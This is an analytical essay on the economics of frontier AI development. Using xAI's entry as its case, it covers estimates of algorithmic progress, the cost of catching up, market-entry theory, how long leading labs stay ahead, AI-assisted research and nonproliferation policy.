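Even with perfect figures, a harder problem would remain, because a company decides how much compute to use after small trials have shown it how good its methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises this objection to an earlier study of many models. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, a regression attributes to data the gains that came from methods. The bias can also run the other way. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic's methods are so good that it can beat xAI with modest amounts of data and has no reason to use more.

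He simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when better methods went with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when they went with less data, at a correlation of −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumptions.

The developer effects in the MIT study remove part of this bias because they account for any lasting advantage a company has. They cannot correct for a company saving its largest run for its best ideas, or show how a company got its chips. Investors funded Colossus partly because of who worked at xAI, but the regression counts the resulting operations only as compute. The study therefore supports the view that xAI needed a very large training run to reach the frontier, but it does not show that anyone with 100,000 chips would have reached it.

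### How fast the compute requirement falls

Methods also improve across the whole industry, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the best-known estimate, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others that covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In that study, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually round to three.

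Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate with the method behind the ECI. They assume that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, in three generations of Llama. The average was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

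e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated using twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He chose a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index and measured how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

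Grok 3 shows how fragile the higher estimates are. It was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used far more compute than the score required, not because training had become ten times as efficient in a week. Yet the trend line for that score put the efficiency gain at 30,000 times a year. One reader argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the whole result. When Scher recalculated without them, the average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16.

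The comparison with Claude also casts doubt on xAI's good showing in the MIT regression. Epoch AI's estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is uncertain, but even the top of its range, 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is less than a quarter of Grok 3's. This supports the impression at the time that xAI was making up for weaker methods with a larger training run.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

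The figures of 6 and 16–60 differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much further better methods would take a developer on the same compute. They excluded distilled models because those also benefit from the compute that went into their teachers. Scher wanted to know how little compute a developer needs to reach a level others have already reached. He included distilled models because it doesn't matter for this question whether the savings come from new ideas or from the outputs of a leading developer's model.

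Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an older example, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a more than thirtyfold saving for a follower, but it would not have helped anyone build the first BERT.

A newcomer can expect the faster rate only while it is behind. Once it catches up, it has no better model to learn from, and its costs depend on the slower rate. The same Epoch AI article puts the overall rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says much of the gain may come from better training data.

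Small developers may benefit less than any of these averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older designs to see what each innovation had contributed. In a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the design it replaced, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times less. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research, attributes 91% of the gains at the 2025 frontier to two innovations that work better at larger scales. The largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate far beyond their data. If they are right, a company needs a lot of computing power to get the full benefit of published methods.

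### The cost of entry in 2023 and 2026

Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year, the cautious estimate, and the largest training runs grow fivefold, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found. After two years, a newcomer can match the leading model from two years earlier with one-ninth (3 × 3) of the compute, but a run at the new frontier takes 25 times (5 × 5) as much as the old one. The table applies these rates to GPT-4, again assuming 40% efficiency and $2 per chip-hour.

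| Training run | Operations | H100 chips and time | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released in March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 for 58 days | $28 million |
| Matching GPT-4 in March 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 for 64 days | $3 million |
| The new frontier in March 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 for 145 days | $690 million |

Real models came close to both predictions. Grok 3's estimated compute was 8% below the table's frontier run, and DeepSeek-V3, which was better than the original GPT-4, took about 1.5 times the operations predicted in the second row. An entrant in 2023 therefore had to aim for a training run about 25 times as large as the one behind the best model it could see. A company that had bought only enough chips to repeat GPT-4 would have ended up with a model that others could soon make for a few million dollars.

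At the same rates, an entrant in late 2026 faces a starker choice. Matching GPT-4 would now take less than $0.5 million of chip time, but the result would have no commercial value because better open-weight models are free to download. Matching Grok 3 in February 2027 would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 days on xAI's first 100,000 chips. Training a frontier model would take 1.15 × 10²⁸ operations, or 133 days on 2.5 million H100s. Newer chips are roughly two and a half times as fast, so the same run would still need about a million of them.

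That last figure may well be too high. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that even a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI could hardly spare that many from its research and its customers. If the largest runs have grown only threefold a year since Grok 3, the largest in February 2027 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 900,000 H100s the same 133 days.

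An entrant can also choose to stay somewhat behind. At the original rates, the leader's run of *t* years ago was 5^*t* times smaller than today's, and better methods have since cut the requirement by another 3^*t*. The cost of matching it is therefore

today's frontier compute ÷ 15^*t*

or about a quarter of the leader's compute for a model six months behind. A company that repeated Grok 3's training run in early 2027 would have one-twenty-fifth of the frontier compute and would come out about 14 months behind. With Scher's median rate of 16 instead of 3, it would be about 9 months behind. In February 2025, a run of that size had put xAI two to four months behind.

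## What the economics of entry predicts, and how the case fits

Whether a frontier model is worth the cost of building depends on how many other companies will be selling one. Economists have studied the decision to enter a market in many industries, and two of their theories make nearly opposite predictions for AI.

### High fixed costs and few leaders

In September 2023, two months after Musk announced xAI, Vipra and Korinek predicted in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that very few companies would lead in AI. They argued that a developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, and then pays relatively little for each answer. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has to charge $11 per million to break even, while one that sells ten times as many can charge $2. Economists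 call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can plan a holiday and check a program for errors.

Early developers had also secured much of the scarce talent, data and computing power. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, since the engineers and chips needed there are easier to find. They thought the $1.2 billion Microsoft had reportedly spent on a supercomputer for OpenAI would not keep rivals out for long, and that the serious barrier would come with larger models.

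Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of the same paper. They counted 16 laboratories whose models beat the original GPT-4 on the Arena, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI's best model was expected to win only about 58% of contests against Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Grok-2 ranked third, and they took its rise as a sign of how open the market was "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". The Arena probably overstated Grok-2's ability, since even its December version was three months behind on the ECI.

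The revision treats monopoly as a risk rather than the likely outcome. Rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether costs or the market would grow faster. They pointed out that digital platforms also competed fiercely and lost money for years before only one or a few survived. The journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), still describes the competition as fierce and still warns about monopoly.

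The 2023 prediction was about half right. Vipra and Korinek expected competition behind the frontier, and sixteen laboratories passed a model that was 20 months old. The presence of four close rivals at the top fits a natural monopoly less well. It does fit their looser forecast of a small number of leaders, but almost any outcome would. Reasoning models have also weakened the cost argument for a natural monopoly, because they make each extra answer more expensive.

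### Spending that grows with the market

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton explained why a growing market often does not make room for more and more firms, as it would if the cost of entry stayed fixed. Where customers reward quality, a larger market makes it worth spending more on quality, and a firm cannot get that money back if it leaves. Economists call such spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose how much to spend.

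Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $10 billion after running costs. Each can spend either $1 billion or $4 billion on its next model. Equally good models split the market, while a better one takes 90% of it. The table shows a developer's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival spends $1 billion | Rival spends $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends $1 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Developer spends $4 billion | 5 | 1 |

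Each developer does better by spending $4 billion whatever its rival does, so both spend it and each makes a profit of $1 billion, although each would make $4 billion if neither did. A third developer that also spent $4 billion would take in $3.3 billion and lose $0.7 billion.

In a market worth only $4 billion, nobody would have escalated, because 90% of $4 billion is less than the better model costs. Everyone would have spent $1 billion, and up to four developers could have covered their costs. The market's growth has therefore cut the number of leaders from four to two. If customers had not cared about quality, it could have risen to ten. (The example ignores price cuts, which would lower all these numbers.)

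*Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) tested the theory on data from many markets and found support for most of its predictions. Where firms compete through advertising or research, the minimum level of concentration was higher and fell more slowly as the market grew. In relatively large markets, competition in this spending could shut newcomers out altogether.

The spending in SpaceX's accounts looks a lot like such a race. Capital spending in the company's AI segment was about seven times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2024, but Grok still lost ground because its rivals were also spending heavily. xAI's arrival is consistent with the theory, which predicts a limit on the number of leaders but not which companies they will be.

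Whether the theory applies to AI depends on how strongly customers prefer the best model. If the better model in the example took only 60% of the market, the developer that escalated would make $2 billion instead of $4 billion, so neither would escalate. Someone who wants emails summarised may be content with a cheap open-weight model, while a programmer may pay for the best one. The race could then leave two or three companies at the top and many below them, which is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted.

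### Contestable markets and rented chips

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982) that the number of firms may matter little. If a newcomer can use the same technology as an established firm and recover its investment when it leaves, it can enter whenever prices rise above costs, take a profit and leave before the established firm responds. The threat of entry alone keeps prices down, even if there is only one seller. Airlines were a favourite example because they can move a plane to another route, but later studies found that fares still depended on how many airlines actually flew a route.

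The rental market for computing does bring AI closer to this case, because it makes entering and leaving cheaper. This was hard to foresee in 2023. InterMedia, a journal on media and telecoms policy, wrote that a new developer's only practical alternative to renting from Google, Amazon or Microsoft was partnering with them. xAI rented from Oracle, built its own data centre and has since started renting out computing itself.

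Renting chips reduces a company's possible loss but does not eliminate it, because rent is a sunk cost. Repeating Grok 3's training run would take about 130 million chip-hours on chips two and a half times as fast as the H100. At the $11.50 per chip-hour that Google's contract with SpaceX implies, this would cost about $1.5 billion. If the model attracted no customers, a company that had rented its chips would have almost nothing to sell, whereas one that had bought them could still rent them out.

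AI fits the theory's other conditions less well. xAI took 23 months to reach the frontier, which gave its rivals plenty of time to respond. OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place on the Arena, as Korinek and Vipra observed. An entrant may also have to rent computing capacity from a competitor, as Reflection does from SpaceX.

Risk makes even a modest sunk cost more of a deterrent. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck argues that the full cost of entry, adjusted for risk, can be far larger than the amount a firm stands to lose. One reason is that waiting has value. Suppose entry costs $1 billion and is equally likely to bring in $3 billion or nothing. Entering now gives an expected profit of $0.5 billion. A company that can wait a year to learn the outcome, and enter only if it is good, has an expected profit of $1 billion.

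But in AI the price of entry rises during the wait. If it grows 2.4-fold, as the cost of the largest training runs has each year, waiting is worth only $0.3 billion and entering now is better. This may partly explain why investors gave xAI so much money so early.

Sunk costs can also keep firms in an industry. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry, apparently because firms that could not recover their money stayed on. Unlike a chemical plant, though, an AI developer falls behind when it stops spending, because AI models are not interchangeable the way chemicals of one kind are.

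### What competition authorities expected

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at the industry in May 2023. Its first report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), counted about 160 models and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the new entrants, according to Mondaq's *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report*. The CMA was unsure what later entrants would be able to do. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright lists five uncertainties from the report: whether developers would need private data, whether they would need ever larger models, whether they would need cutting-edge performance, whether the big technology companies would have too many advantages, and whether open models would run into licence restrictions or run out of funding. The CMA also warned of a "winner-takes-most" outcome, according to Clifford Chance's *AI Foundation Models* (2024).

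By April 2024 the CMA was more worried, although the number of known models had passed 330. Its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) described three risks: companies that control essential inputs might restrict access to them, powerful companies might use their position in other markets to steer customers' choices, and partnerships might strengthen companies that were already powerful. These risks all concern established companies rather than a newcomer that can buy every input it needs.

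In January 2025, a month before Grok 3's release, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their partner's cloud services, and the staff thought the partnerships might lead cloud companies to limit other developers' access to computing. One party believed that only a few companies could get past the current frontier, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*.

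xAI soon became one of those few, without selling a stake to a large cloud company. The FTC's staff had not ruled this out, since they stated that their report was not a formal economic analysis of the market. Its influence is doubtful in any case. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted that the Trump administration's priorities seemed to be changing what the FTC pursues.

The authorities identified the right inputs but paid little attention to wealthy outsiders. Their concern about dependence has proved better founded. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that a choice of several models can hide reliance on the same cloud or chip supplier. xAI's entry gave customers another model, but it also led two rivals, Anthropic and Google, to rent computing power from xAI's owner.

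### Six inputs as barriers to entry

Bain counts an input as a barrier to entry if it protects established firms' profits, while Stigler counts it only if newcomers alone bear its cost. The table's verdicts are judgements based on the evidence about xAI and its rivals.

| Input | Barrier by Bain's definition | Barrier by Stigler's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Yes | Not in 2024, somewhat since |
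| Chips | Yes, while they were scarce | Only the wait for delivery |
| Power | Yes | Partly in 2024, yes by 2026 |
| Staff | Weak | Yes |
| Data | No | Slight |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes |

Lack of capital kept out most companies that had the other inputs. But xAI reached the frontier on less money than OpenAI had raised, so it did not pay more than its predecessors. In 2025 capital came closer to being a Stigler barrier, a cost that entrants bear and incumbents do not, because xAI had to borrow at high interest while Google could pay for its data centres out of profits. OpenAI also tried to make capital harder to get. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 it asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. Nvidia joined xAI's funding round two months later.

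Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had about 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, so nearly every newcomer had to wait for Nvidia's chips. Established developers had to wait too, although Google also had chips of its own design. Late buyers at least get faster chips for their money. For power, entering late is a disadvantage, because a company that already has a grid connection does not have to bring in turbines, and the wait for turbines has grown since xAI needed them.

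Staff are a barrier mainly by Stigler's definition. A newcomer can hire researchers from the leaders, but it has to pay a premium to make them switch, as Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind avoided that premium for many of their researchers by recruiting them before the bidding began. Good researchers also prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a newcomer short of computing power has trouble hiring. DeepSeek succeeded with a home-grown team instead, but few other companies have.

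Data has mattered less than either paper predicted. By 2024, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a survey that Korinek and Vipra cite. These blocks hurt newcomers most, since older developers had already copied much of the text. xAI could use posts from X, but DeepSeek came about as close to the frontier without a social network.

Distribution is the barrier that xAI has not overcome. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI, and Korinek and Vipra expected users' inertia to protect the market leader. Unlike ChatGPT, every later chatbot had to win people away from an established one. Even with X to promote it, Grok had attracted few paying subscribers by the end of 2025. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which many programmers already paid for.

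### Entry by the owner of several large companies

We may learn little about ordinary start-ups from xAI. Musk's regular investors and his other companies helped with most of the six inputs, from X's users to Tesla's place in the queue for chips. Korinek and Vipra concede much of this when they refer to someone willing to spend the requisite amounts, since very few people can spend that much.

The objection matters little for OpenAI or Google. One capable entrant is enough to threaten their profits, whether it is a billionaire's company or a small startup, and others have the means to enter, such as Meta, Xiaomi and several sovereign wealth funds. But xAI's success is poor evidence that a founder with a good team and a few hundred million dollars could enter. Inflection and Character.AI are better guides for such a founder, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part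 in both companies giving up their independence.

The other companies that came close to the frontier had unusual backing too. DeepSeek had its hedge fund, Moonshot had Alibaba and Tencent, OpenAI had Microsoft, and Anthropic had Amazon and Google.

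## How long a leading developer can stay ahead

Sutton's theory helps explain why the market supports only a few leading developers, but not how long any of them stays ahead. That depends on whether one means ahead of every other developer or ahead of those outside the leading group. Since early 2024, first place on the ECI has passed back and forth between three companies, and no other company has held it.

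### First place on the ECI

GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays in first place, because a company often replaces its own model. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, OpenAI replaced its own model in 8 of the 17 changes at the top. The table combines consecutive records by the same company.

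| Developer | Period in first place | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 23 |
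| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | From June 2026 | 84 by 1 September |

OpenAI had the best public model for 81% of the time from GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, and for 73% of the time after Claude 3 Opus ended OpenAI's first long lead. It regained the lead 16 to 84 days after each of its first four losses. So individual models lose their lead quickly, but one company led for most of three and a half years.

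Some models took the lead by margins too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data but was 0.3 points behind it in an earlier edition, so Anthropic's latest lead depends on how Epoch AI estimated the scores. If a model had to beat the leader by two points, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, only nine models would have taken first place since GPT-4. Eight of them are OpenAI's, and the ninth is Gemini 3 Pro, which led for 23 days. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by only 0.04 points.

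The leaders were also close in late 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the AA index, PYMNTS reported, but it was clearly ahead only at its most expensive setting. Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tied at 62 one setting lower.

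### The three leaders and everyone else

Eighteen models, including GPT-4, have held the ECI record. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have each come close.

The next table, calculated from the same data, shows the outside model with the shortest lag in each half-year since July 2024. A lag can look very short when the leader has just made a big jump, so the last column gives the time since the most recent record the model beat.

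| Date | Model | Lag (months) | Months since the last record it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| February 2026 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 4.4 | 5.3 |

By either measure, outsiders were further behind in 2026 than in 2024. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the common impression that everyone is catching up.

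Outsiders are closest to the leaders when they release a model. The gap grows between releases because the leaders keep improving. Until Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, the highest outside score in the data was Grok 4's, which o3 had passed more than nine months earlier. Grok 4.1 might have shortened that gap, but Epoch AI has no score for it.

Chinese developers have been further back, trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The minimum is longer than DeepSeek-R1's lag of 1.1 months, but it fits the last column of the table. R1 came out a month after o1, which had scored three points higher, and four months after o1-mini, the most recent record holder it outscored.

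### What the open-weight lag leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading model, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model had not been significantly better. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of their resampled data.

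That rule is lenient. If it required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap was eight points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. So six or seven months is a better estimate of how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as today's leader.

Even that estimate of the lag may be too short. Developers of open-weight models seem to train more heavily for public tests, and their models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of this could be because testers may use outside companies to run Chinese models, to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run them badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

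Test scores are also a poor guide to whether customers can do their work with a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although it scored very close to o1 on the ECI. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By this standard, open models were catching up in 2026, even though their lag on the ECI had grown slightly.

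### Why leads might stay short

The economist Brad DeLong argues that the leaders are losing their advantage. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he argues that if the top model's edge on the ECI has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He thinks it is closer to "commodity-silicon-with-fine-tuning land", where the money goes to companies that adapt a model to a customer's data and procedures.

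His percentages are weak evidence, because the ECI has no natural zero. A model at 159 is 6% ahead of one at 150, but adding 100 points to every score would cut that lead to 3.6% without changing anything about the models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* makes a similar case without percentages. Rivals needed a year to match GPT-4, and since then new leaders have appeared more often and improved less on the previous leader.

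There are good reasons to expect competitors to catch up. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but xAI still offered a reasoning model five months later. Researchers change employers and take their judgement with them. A competitor that hears which ideas worked also does not have to pay to repeat every failed experiment. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while the final training run for GPT-4.5 would have cost between $170 million and $790 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the $5 billion must have paid for other models, small trials and failed ideas, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much went on the failures.

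All of this helps a company only while it is behind, so it explains why followers usually lag by months, but not how one would take first place. The three leaders all run their own experiments on a huge scale, and the lead among them probably changes mainly because they finish models at different times.

### Rising costs and withheld models

Rising costs should lengthen the lead that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold over other developers more than the lead any one of them holds over the other two. If the largest training runs keep getting 2.4 times as expensive each year, fewer outsiders can afford them, but all three companies can. But Meta and SpaceX can afford them too, and Moonshot gained about 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, more than the frontier did, although American export controls limit its supply of chips.

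A company could also extend its lead by not releasing its best model. Competitors could then not train on the model's outputs or even find out what is possible. Lags measured between public releases would understate the lead even more than they do now.

A developer that holds a model back when competitors are close gives up time in the lead. If a better model will come out in about seven weeks, a two-month delay uses up all of that time. technologik points out in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that laboratories "have strong incentives to see these systems deployed".

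In April 2026 Anthropic held back a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from everyone except selected partners. In November it restricted particular abilities instead. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only verified organisations can use it. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, it found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reported. Restrictions like these may well protect a lead in cybersecurity, but they do less to protect a general lead, since anyone can still pay to use Fable 5.2 and study its answers.

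### AI that speeds up AI research

The most serious argument for longer leads is that a developer's best model could help it build the next one faster. Anthropic already relies on Claude for most of its programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

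speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that the faster part took up and *s* is how many times faster it has become.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does all of it instantly, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require at least half of the work to take no time. The figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that it has seen no sustained doubling of its pace. However, Claude may also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The calculation leaves these out, although they would add to progress without saving time on existing work.

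Public results do not show an acceleration either. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, and Fable 5 was only half a point above that line in June 2026. But if progress sped up inside a company during the summer, the effect would show up only in later models.

Economists do not agree on what to expect. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* break the feedback from better models to faster research into separate effects and ask how strong each one is. The least certain is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. A shortage of data, computing power or experiments could stop an acceleration early, but they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. They therefore cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, although they call their estimates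 "very loose".

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied growth across the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Good ideas get harder to find, which slows research. Automation can offset this because progress in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors was enough to make growth explosive within six years.

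Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. It predicts that AI will become central to development, but that each added agent and chip will bring more repetition and waste. Anthropic is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is on a path where 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more while still choosing the direction.

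Even if the leader's progress speeds up sharply, its lead measured in time does not necessarily grow. Suppose that AI doubles the leader's progress from 14 to 28 points a year, and that a competitor three months behind gets the same boost when its model reaches the level at which the leader's boost began. The competitor stays three months behind, though the gap in points grows from 3.5 to 7. If the competitor gets no boost and continues at 14 points a year, its lag grows to seven and a half months after one year.

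How long a lead lasts therefore depends on whether a follower with an equally good model can speed up its research as much as the leader did. The follower might not have enough chips to run thousands of AI systems as researchers, in which case the barrier would shift further from staff to computing power. But leaders sell the same models that their own engineers use, which gives competitors part of the benefit unless the terms of service stop them.

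### xAI's gain and loss of ground

xAI never held the ECI record, so its history says little about how long one of the three leaders can stay first. It says more about the group's lead, which xAI reduced to between two and four months in early 2025. The group had no patent or secret that could keep out a newcomer with several billion dollars. It then pulled away again without having to do anything about xAI in particular.

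Between Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.6 in August 2026, xAI's score rose by 9.2 points while the record rose by 15. xAI had improved much faster before then, but over this period its pace was about 60% of the frontier's. Moonshot, which had nothing comparable to xAI's Colossus 2, released Kimi K3 a month before Grok 4.6. Kimi K3 scored a point higher, though that margin is too small to be sure which model is better.

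xAI could afford a large data centre but still fell behind the frontier, which is evidence against the idea that rising costs alone decide who stays ahead. xAI may also have fallen behind for reasons of its own, such as the loss of its founders, and a better-run company might have kept up. Meta's recovery after Llama 4 fits this explanation.

If AI takes over much of AI research, xAI's chips may become more useful for catching up. But SpaceX rents a large share of them to Anthropic and Google, two of the companies xAI would have to catch.

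### Evidence to look for in 2027

No company other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has set an ECI record in almost four years. A record by a fourth company would be the clearest sign that their lead is short. Grok 5 is a weaker test because even if it passes Claude Opus 5.5 by early February, as Musk has predicted, xAI will be less far behind than it has been recently but still not at the frontier.

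The open-weight lag is a useful measure because Epoch AI can recalculate it with the same method. Under the stricter rule, it was six months in early 2026. If it stays there or falls, methods are still spreading about as fast as the leaders find new ones. A rise to nine months or more, on both private and public tests, would suggest that costs or withheld models have started to help the leaders stay ahead.

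OpenAI's longest time in first place since GPT-4 is 216 days, the record for a single company. A longer lead in 2027 would be evidence that leads are lengthening, particularly if the company stayed at least two points ahead throughout. If that company had no more computing power than its closest competitors, faster AI-assisted research would become a more likely explanation for its lead.

The pace of the frontier is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176, and about 184 a year later. Scores well above this trend would show that progress had sped up, but they would support the case for longer leads only if the followers had not sped up too. If Moonshot, Meta and xAI were still four to six months behind at the end of 2027, AI would have accelerated research for everyone, and the leaders would be about as many months ahead as before.

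Release dates alone can't show how long a developer can stay ahead, because the leader may be using a much better model internally. Outsiders would need to know when each model finished training and how much it sped up the company's research. METR notes that laboratories have begun to publish data on AI's role in their research, and the economists' paper includes a wish list of other data they could release.

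## What the case means for limiting the spread of frontier AI

A government that wants to keep dangerous AI in few hands can try to stop new developers from reaching the frontier or try to stop existing abilities from spreading to more people. xAI's rise is mainly evidence about how hard it is to stop new developers. How hard it is to stop existing abilities from spreading depends more on how cheaply others can copy older models.

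Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, calls these frontier targets and fixed-capability targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that building the best model of the day takes ever more chips, so a regulator has only a few very large projects to watch, while a fixed capability gets cheaper to build every year. At the rates used earlier, a regulator trying to contain GPT-4's abilities would now have to find projects less than one-fiftieth the size of the original.

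### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made an unusually explicit case for nonproliferation in 2025, a few months before Wang took charge of Meta's AI division. They wanted to keep terrorists from using AI to engineer a disease or shut down a power grid. Toner describes their three remedies: governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help attackers.

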